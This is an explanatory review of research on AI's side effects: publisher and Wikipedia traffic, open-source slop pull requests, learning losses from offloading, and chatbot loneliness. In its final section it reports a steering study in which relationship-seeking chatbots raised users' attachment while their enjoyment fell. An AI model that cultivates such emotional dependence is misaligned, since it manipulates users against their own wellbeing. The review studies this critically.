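A firm's gain can reach other people through lower prices, which is a pecuniary effect, or when others learn from the firm without paying. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. His result applies more to companies that develop a technology than to those that use it, and AI could turn out differently if a few developers can charge high prices.

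National statistics count gains in market output no matter who receives them. Economist Alex Imas's running review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found gains in individual studies but none in the aggregate data. Since a large upward revision to the US figures, Imas has seen signs of an AI effect, according to a March 2026 update, but says this is not the final word. Many other factors also affect aggregate productivity, and most executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey had noticed no change at their own firms.

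### When an answer replaces a visit

A website that publishes free information usually earns money from visits, through advertising or by turning some readers into subscribers. If an AI summary answers the reader's question on the search page, the reader doesn't need to visit the website. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) warns that this could sharply reduce the incentive to create or report new information.

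Losing readers to a better product is normally a pecuniary effect, like a gas company's losses to electricity. But AI answers depend on publishers' work, and publishers often receive nothing for it. If a newspaper loses readers this way and drops its court reporter, everyone who would have learned of a case loses, including people who rely on chatbots. Showing this wider harm therefore requires evidence that people write less, as well as evidence that publishers lose visits.

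#### News publishers

The fall in publishers' traffic is easy to show. Flynn and Fischer's *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (2026) cites Similarweb data showing that visits to top American news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. This 30% fall exaggerates the trend because the starting month included a presidential election. Ziff Davis, a large publisher, says its unpaid referrals from Google fell by about 37%, according to Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (2026).

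Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) uses broader data from Chartbeat, which supplies analytics to thousands of websites. It reports that search referrals fell over two years by 60% at Chartbeat's smallest clients and 22% at its largest. Total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, partly because more readers came directly or followed links within a site. Axios considers a decline of that size normal after an election year. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of referrals, far too few to replace those lost from search.

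Some of the decline in publishers' traffic began before AI summaries. Harry Clarkson-Bennett argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (2026) that readers had been losing the habit of visiting publishers directly, and that AI is not the root cause. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) partly supports this. Before Google introduced AI Overviews (summaries above its search results) in the United States in May 2024, newspapers were losing direct visits, but their search traffic held roughly steady. Both fell afterwards. The timing suggests that the summaries reduced search traffic, but Google also changed its ranking algorithm that August.

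*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid results per search, while people whose extension hid it clicked on 0.61, so the overview cut clicks by 38%. Where Google offered no overview, the two groups behaved alike.

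Participants searched equally often in both groups, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Across all searches, websites lost about one visit for every ten searches. Participants without the overviews rated their search experience no worse, which suggests that the summaries saved them little, although a survey after two weeks could miss small time savings. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen add that visitors who clicked stayed no longer when overviews were present, contrary to Google's claim that the feature sends websites better traffic.

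The experiment is strong evidence that AI Overviews reduce visits from desktop searches. It can't show how much of any publisher's total decline in visits AI Overviews caused, because that depends on what its readers search for and how many of them use phones.

Chatbots may also draw people away from search engines. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough because a session can contain many questions and often involves a task, such as drafting a letter, that would never have led to a website.

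Twenty to 30 weeks after starting to use ChatGPT, households made about 39% fewer conventional searches than households that had not yet started. But households chose when to start, perhaps because their needs were changing, so Shi and colleagues also used a date that OpenAI chose, 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts. Newly eligible households used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches showed no detectable overall change. Searches did fall by 36% among households that had previously searched relatively little. Some of the new ChatGPT use evidently did not replace searches, so counting every chatbot question as a lost search would overstate the damage.

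#### Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect of Google's AI Overviews using Wikipedia's published data on visits from search engines. It compares about half a million English articles with their German counterparts, and a similar number with their French ones, before and after May 2024. Google did not introduce the summaries by default in the European Union until 2025, so the German and French articles show roughly what would have happened to the English articles without them.

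Search visits to English Wikipedia articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. These figures replace an earlier estimate of about 15%, which *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) still cites. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect came from American readers, their search visits fell by roughly 12 to 14%.

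The main weakness is that the estimated effect of AI Overviews would also include the effect of anything else that changed English readers' habits after May 2024, such as faster adoption of chatbots. The matched articles and the similar trends before May make a large error of this kind less likely, but they cannot rule it out.

Fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers, since editors usually start as readers, but the evidence for this is limited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues in which Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers after ChatGPT launched. The study found weaker evidence that editing declined.

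AI search can increase user contributions to a site. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found more comments and more commenters on Reddit after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. AI Overviews cite Reddit unusually often, so the result may not apply to sites that receive fewer links.

#### Stack Overflow

The clearest case of people writing less in public is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. When they ask a chatbot instead, the answer isn't published for others to find. Two 2024 studies, by Burtch and colleagues and by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that participation fell after ChatGPT's launch. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it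 was then less useful. Within six months of the launch, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites.

This is much better evidence than the site's own trend would be, but it covers only early 2023 and does not measure what the missing pages were worth. Some of the questions on them would have been repeats, and programmers who got faster answers from ChatGPT were better off.

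### The work of checking cheap text

Writing a plausible report or piece of code used to take enough effort to discourage people who had little to offer. AI removes most of that effort, but someone still has to read the result. If the sender has no contract with the reader and pays nothing for the reader's time, that time is an external cost.

The best measurements come from open-source software, because the work happens in public. Anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a "pull request", and the project's maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to merge it. In January 2026 cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. The share of valid reports had dropped from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

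To find out whether such cases are typical, Afroz and colleagues analysed 1.2 million pull requests to 294 popular projects. They projected the pattern of 2023 and 2024 into 2025 and compared it with the actual figures. Pull requests ran 6.8% above the projection, about 520 more a week, or fewer than two per project. Maintainers merged roughly 41% of pull requests from one-time contributors, compared with a projected 50%.

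These results fit the complaints only in part. One-time contributors accounted for about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and regular contributors for nearly all the rest. The overall merge rate fell by just 1%, so projects probably gained more accepted changes as well as more rejected ones. Bug reports and feature requests, which the researchers had expected to increase, were 8% below the projection. The study had no comparison group and did not identify which submissions used AI, so other changes in 2025 could have contributed to these results.

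*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted only pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop" or AI spam. It found 1,786 up to July 2026 in a search of 10,000 popular projects. The monthly number rose from five or fewer for most of the first year to between 327 and 342 in each of the last three months.

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any labelled submissions, and two of those projects had 42% of the total. These counts are a minimum, because most maintainers who reject a poor submission probably don't label it. Some labels may also be wrong, since maintainers' reasons ranged from code that failed to build to a feeling that it looked like AI. Raskin and colleagues' findings don't support the idea that every open-source project is overwhelmed. A few well-known projects bear a heavy burden, but neither study measured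 how many hours maintainers spend on it.

The same mechanism could affect journal and conference reviewers, teachers and office workers, but the open-source figures do not apply to them. Maintainers usually close a flagged pull request within three days and can do so without giving a reason, whereas a journal normally owes authors a considered decision and a teacher has to mark every essay. When an office worker sends a colleague a poor draft, the same employer benefits from the writer's saved time and pays for the reader's extra time, so it has a reason to fix the problem if it notices. A productivity study that timed only the writer would leave out the reader's extra time.

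AI can also do some of the checking. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 48% said they were likely to use AI reviewers as a first filter and 39% said they were unlikely to. A larger share, 73%, favoured stricter automated tests, which catch faulty code whoever wrote it. People with strong views may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited through their own networks and by emailing people from the projects they had studied. The survey also measured intentions rather than time saved. A filter would also have to be accurate. Maintainers still merged two in five one-time contributions in 2025, and a filter that turned away all newcomers would have rejected these.

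## Learning, skill and persistence

Users value chatbots in large part because they save effort. When the purpose of a task is to learn, that effort may be what builds the skill, so help that improves a student's homework can leave them less prepared for a later exam. Students can also learn from the same help if they use it to understand the material.

### Cognitive offloading and how to test its effects

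Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a written list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work of a task. It usually improves the result, but performance can drop when the aid is missing. People strengthen their knowledge by recalling facts, choosing a method and correcting their own mistakes, and they miss that practice when they hand over these steps.

How much learning students miss depends on how much of the work they hand over. A student who multiplies with a calculator still has to work out what to multiply, but one who pastes a whole problem into a chatbot and copies the answer does none of the reasoning. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", a term from Shaw and Nave.

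Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, model the overall effect on learning as the gain from tutoring minus the losses from delegation. Explanations on demand help students learn more from each minute of reading. But a student who lets the AI write an essay gets no practice in writing and has less reason to read, because the quality of the essay no longer depends on what the student knows.

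Scores achieved with AI can't show which effect is larger, since they include the AI's own work. Researchers therefore decide by chance who gets the AI, let both groups practise, take the AI away and give everyone the same test:

effect on learning = average unaided score of the group that had AI − average unaided score of the group that did not

The answer also depends on what the comparison group does. An AI tutor may look good compared with a textbook but poor compared with a human teacher.

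### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so participants could just type "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers used skipping to measure persistence. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes.

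| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group vs comparison group | Skipped: AI group vs comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% vs 73% | 20% vs 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% vs 77% | 10% vs 7% (not significant) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% vs 89% | 8% vs 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were weak at fractions could reach three with the AI's help. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 25% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 16, because the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI.

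Ten minutes of AI help is unlikely to erase an adult's knowledge of arithmetic. The comparison group had just practised on similar problems, which may explain part of the gap between the groups, and the AI group may also have been less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. Their participants also earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist once the help was gone. Nobody retested them the next day, so the effect could be brief.

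In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. This fits the theory, but people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, far more than the comparison group, who had also worked without AI. The people who made different choices therefore probably differed in ability or motivation, even though their earlier scores were similar.

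### When access to AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool they liked, and about two-thirds of those did. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, the group with access was still 3.9 points ahead.

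The later gain is less certain (p = 0.068, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because students with AI access broke the rules more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 17 to 22% of the first gain. They observed no violations a week later, when the students who had been given AI access also wrote somewhat better essays without it.

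People practice fractions by solving problems, which GPT-5 could do for participants, but they learn about gene editing largely by reading and understanding, which an explanation can speed up. Students with AI access shifted about 5% of their study time from writing to reading and searching.

The incentives also differed. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for each correct test answer, with 30 prizes of $100, so the students had a reason to learn the material as well as finish the essay. They also had little to gain by hurrying, and both groups studied for about 33 minutes. At home, a student might use AI to finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes caution that their result does not show that widespread AI use will raise learning.

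In the chat logs, 56% of the Middlebury students with access to the AI asked it to explain concepts, and 29% asked it to draft text. Students who used the AI only to do the work for them submitted much better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later. That group had only six or seven people, and its size depends on judgement. In the July version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes put 32% of AI users in this group, but in the October revision they put 9% there.

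Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly steered learners towards one way of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering people away from ready-made answers raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.2 SD would move an average student ahead of about 58% of the group. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. How people use AI therefore affects what they learn, but advice alone may not be enough to change the outcome.

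Across 14 other trials that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, access to AI raised unaided scores by an average of 0.19 SD. Many of those trials used specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. Some of the wider literature is poor. A 2025 analysis by Wang and Fan combined 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT improved learning, but the journal has since retracted it, according to the National Education Policy Center. By then it had more than 500 citations, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

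### Schools and universities

In the best-known school trial, run by Bastani and colleagues in Turkey in 2023, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Rismanchian and colleagues report that access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on the later unaided exam by 17%. Students who used a second version, which gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the later exam than users of the ordinary version. As in the fractions experiments, the trial's researchers had loaded the practice questions into the AI beforehand, which made copying answers unusually easy.

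A trial in a university course on mathematical proof found no clear effect of an AI support system on exam scores. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 students received early access to the system and 78 had to wait. Early access raised homework scores by 2.6 points, but the two groups averaged 70.0 and 71.5 on an exam without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who had to wait may have used ordinary chatbots at home, which would make any effect harder to detect.

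#### Mathematics tests under supervision

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary use, using data from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to manipulate a plot. Between ChatGPT's release and autumn 2025, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

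They then examined tests that place students in college mathematics courses. When the tests were supervised, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over 11 quarters (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). For a student with an 80% chance of answering correctly (odds of 4 to 1), a 25% fall in the odds would reduce that chance to 75% (3 to 1).

The loss is therefore about 5 percentage points for a student who starts at 80%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a much larger drop, from about 80% to 60%, and describes it as a 25% reduction in the odds. These figures are inconsistent, because a drop from 80% to 60% would reduce the odds by more than 60%.

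In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. AI use explains why scores fell under supervision and rose without it, which pandemic disruption or a change in the curriculum would not easily explain. The main weakness is that the researchers could not see who used AI. The data on study time and test results also come from different groups of students, so they cannot show that the students who hurried through their practice later did badly. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

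#### A Chinese county over 30 months

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. They compared score changes among pupils who started using AI with those among pupils who never did. After about six months of use, homework scores had risen by 18% and time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores in monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%.

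Entrance-exam scores took longer to fall, perhaps because those exams cover several years of material. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college one. These are the longest-term results in any of the studies here, but they depend on the few pupils who started early. Strömberg and colleagues also could not check whether those pupils would have kept pace with their classmates on the entrance exams without AI.

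About four-fifths of established users finished their homework faster than almost any pupil without AI, and this group had most of the exam losses. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. Losses also grew with use, from 5% among pupils who reported at most an hour a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more.

The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls the study careful but the effect "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. The 1.4 SD fall in monthly scores is more than four times the 0.31 SD gain from an AI tutoring programme in Nigeria. It is also surprising because the homework time saved was only 5 to 6% of a pupil's study week. Strömberg and colleagues reply that homework is an especially effective form of study and that pupils may have handed other work to AI too.

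Something else could have led pupils both to start using AI and to study less. The World Bank gives the example of parents moving away for work, which is common in parts of China. Such shocks cannot explain most of the result, since only five pupils without AI ever had a comparable fall in scores. Pupils also reported from memory when they started using AI. The study is good evidence that heavy reliance on AI for homework harms exam results, but the size of the loss needs to be confirmed elsewhere. The loss may also be shrinking, since the figure after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in mid-2025.

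### Programmers, doctors and other professionals

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant.

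The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Seven people who asked the AI only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Four others, who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their mistakes, averaged 24% and were the slowest. These groups are far too small to rank the methods. The conditions also encouraged delegation, because Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible.

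In Shen and Tamkin's pilot tests, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway, which is a problem for online experiments in general. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked participants not to use outside help, so hidden AI use could have distorted their results in either direction.

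Other studies of work give mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found signs that customer-support agents learned from AI suggestions. Wiles and colleagues, whom Shen and Tamkin cite, compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because consultants could do more data analysis with it but were no better at the work without it afterwards. This was a missed chance to learn rather than the loss of an existing skill.

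#### The colonoscopy study

The most striking evidence that experts can lose skills comes from Polish doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their hospitals introduced an AI system that flags suspicious growths on the video, but it was available only on some days. Scientific American reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months after.

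This is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had heavier workloads. The detection rate also doesn't show whether doctors became worse at recognising adenomas or paid less attention without the usual alerts. The authors suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused, and co-author Yuichi Mori says more studies are needed to confirm the effect. The system recognises images and is not generative AI, so the study is at most an analogy for chatbots.

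In an older case covering a much longer period, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This shows that long disuse can erode professional skills, but not how quickly, or whether the accountants could soon have relearned them.

#### Critical thinking and the EEG essay study

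*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), an early study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is often cited in public discussion. The researchers used electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record participants' electrical brain activity while they wrote essays. According to Strömberg and colleagues, those who used ChatGPT had weaker connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of their own arguments. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples.

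Weaker connectivity during a task suggests that people worked on it differently. It does not show brain damage or a lasting loss of ability. Someone using a calculator might also show less brain activity than someone doing long division. The memory result is easier to interpret, since people tend to remember less of what they did not write.

Surveys have linked frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking, and office workers report making less mental effort when they use AI. Neither result shows that AI caused a decline in critical thinking. People who dislike analytical work may use AI more, and putting less effort into a routine email may do no harm.

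### Whether users notice the loss

Lost skill is an internality only if users fail to take it into account, so their expectations matter as much as their test scores. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI access had changed, or would have changed, the results they got a week later. Students without access expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain of 3.9, while those with access estimated 3.0.

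People without recent experience of AI may therefore use it too readily because they overestimate how much it will teach them. Experience seems to correct this, at least for a short task. In the programming trial, the AI group correctly reported that they had learned less than the other group. Rismanchian told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that, after several months of polishing papers with ChatGPT, Rismanchian noticed being less able to write without it and stopped using it for writing.

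But the Turkish students did not realise that they had learned less, and a gradual loss may be especially hard to trace to its cause. The Chinese pupils' exam scores fell over about six months while their homework marks rose. Their teachers had little reason to suspect AI, because they usually saw results in only one subject, where large falls are fairly common.

### What no one has measured

No randomised trial has followed people through years of everyday AI use. The Chinese study comes closest in length, but its pupils chose whether to use AI. It is also unclear whether people regain lost skills once they resume practising. If an hour of revision restores a skill, the loss matters much less than it might appear from a short test.

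Little is known about whether these effects carry over to other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested people only on the kind of task they had been helped with, either fractions or reading. They did not test whether someone who gives up sooner on arithmetic also gives up sooner on a difficult book or a problem at work. They worry that brief effects could accumulate into a general loss of persistence, but their experiments cannot show whether this happens.

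A bigger question is how much unaided skill matters to people who will always have AI. Few drivers suffer because satellite navigation has weakened their sense of direction. For a doctor who will always have an image-recognition system, the important figure is how many adenomas the doctor finds with it, not without it. None of the trials described here tested this question properly, which would require comparing skilled and less skilled people who all have AI, including in cases where the AI is wrong.

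The answer probably varies by skill. Shen and Tamkin argue that programmers need to understand code to catch an AI's errors, and that finding errors is the skill the participants who used AI learned least well. More reliable AI would leave fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. Children are also in a different position from adults, such as an accountant who forgets a routine he once understood. A child who never learns fractions may be unable to follow algebra, even with a good explanation.

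### When a private loss becomes a cost to others

A programmer who learns less and later earns less bears that loss personally. Missing skills create an externality when other people depend on them and the price of the AI does not reflect the harm to those people. For example, a patient takes no part in a hospital's decision to buy an AI system. If the doctor's unaided skill declines and the system is unavailable, the doctor may miss the patient's adenoma. Legal liability and quality checks would shift some of the cost back to the hospital, but only if someone notices the error.

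AI also makes skill harder to judge. Teachers use homework to see which pupils need help, and employers use past work to choose applicants. Among the Chinese AI users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks went with lower exam scores. Good marks may then count for less, even for students who do their own work, and schools and employers may have to pay for supervised tests. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that this would be hardest for institutions with little money.

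Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied the same problem among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI even though only one has learned from it. Yao compared users' practice records with entry to major in-person contests that ban AI. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute for practice. Tests without AI can therefore recover some of the lost information about who has learned, but someone has to organise and supervise them.

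Strömberg and colleagues found no sign of direct harm to classmates, as pupils who never used AI did no worse in classes where more of the others used it. But a loss of skill across a whole profession could harm other people even if each person's choice were sensible. If most accountants or programmers could no longer work without AI, a long outage or an error common to all the leading models would affect their clients at the same time. Each worker would have to make the effort to stay in practice, while most of the benefit in such an emergency would go to other people. If employers hire fewer juniors, this could get worse, because those jobs are where people learn the skills. Nobody has estimated how large this risk is.

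Better learning can also benefit other people. If an AI tutor helps a student become a more capable nurse or engineer, future patients and colleagues gain without paying for the tutoring.

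## Loneliness, attachment and wellbeing

Chatbots can also affect how lonely people feel and how much they interact with each other. Only a small part of chatbot use is social. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 1.9% of ChatGPT messages discussed relationships or personal reflection. But many people occasionally use AI this way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots, not companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI.

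The effects at issue are mostly mild and concern ordinary users, unlike suicidal crises and delusions, which are much rarer.

### Why surveys of users mislead

People who confide in chatbots are often worse off than people who don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. The same pattern would appear if chatbots had no effect on wellbeing and unhappy people were more likely to confide in them.

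In an invented town of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Thirty per cent of the lonely people use a chatbot for company, compared with 10% of everyone else. The town has 140 users, of whom 60 (43%) are lonely, and 860 non-users, of whom 140 (16%) are lonely. A survey would find that users were more than twice as likely to be lonely as non-users, even though the chatbot had made nobody lonelier.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over time, which helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first. People whose social use of chatbots had increased tended to report more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, the study found only that people who felt less connected went on to use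 chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media, for *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, that the effects in the two directions were small and of similar size. He cautioned against calling this a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be increasing both their loneliness and their chatbot use.

A study led by Aalto University in Finland has the same difficulty. Researchers compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, and matched them with similar people who had not mentioned it. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness and depression than those of the comparison groups. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, calls the study one of the first causal examinations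 of long-term effects. But in interviews with the researchers, 18 users often said they had turned to an AI companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. Matching people on their earlier posts cannot account for a break-up that happened just before they installed the app.

### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

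A different result from the same trial drew more attention. As 404 Media reports, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk and were not randomly assigned a usage time. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this can't account for events during the trial. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may talk to the chatbot more and also finish the month lonelier. To measure the effect of longer use, researchers would have to assign usage times at random, such as five minutes a day for some people and thirty for others.

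Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the trial than at the beginning, but this is not evidence that the chatbots helped. Everyone had a chatbot, so nobody knows how lonely they would have been without one. People who are unusually lonely when they join a study also tend to feel somewhat better a month later, whatever they do.

### Varying how strongly a model seeks a relationship

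Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's behaviour far more precisely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers identified a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things and showing interest in the user as a friend would. They then added a multiple of it while the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, was writing its replies:

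steered state = original state + λ × relationship-seeking direction

At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is warmest and most personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In a preliminary test with 297 people, the warm, personal behaviour increased steadily with λ and the replies stayed coherent.

The main trial assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. This dose-response design can reveal effects that rise and then fall, which a trial of only the two extremes would miss. Most of the effects peaked in the middle, at λ = 0.5, and people liked the most intense version less. When Kirk and colleagues placed 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, not far from the level that produced the most attachment.

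The table shows how the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) differed from the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). Points are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Feeling connected to the model and understood by it | +10 points |
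| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

Over the four weeks, participants came to enjoy the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, with most of the rise in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. Their feeling of being understood fell by almost as much each week. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which psychologists also see in addiction.

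They counted how many people followed this pattern individually and found that 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. To express how much the model's behaviour mattered, they borrowed a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, this "number needed to harm" was 11. "Harm" is too strong a word here, because the researchers classified the slopes of two sets of ratings and did not diagnose anyone with a dependency.

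Ratings also depend on what people are willing to report, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The share was highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, but it did not differ significantly between the warm versions as a group and the cold ones.

The narrow intervals for emotional and social health make it unlikely that a warmer style had a large effect on either over a month. Everyone in the main trial talked to a model, so the results cannot show whether using AI is better or worse than not using it.

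#### What the single-conversation group adds

A further 1,506 people, also randomly assigned a version, had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. One conversation apparently has no lasting effect. A month after it, the warm versions had raised the wish for future AI companionship by a statistically insignificant 1 point, compared with 6 points after a month of use.

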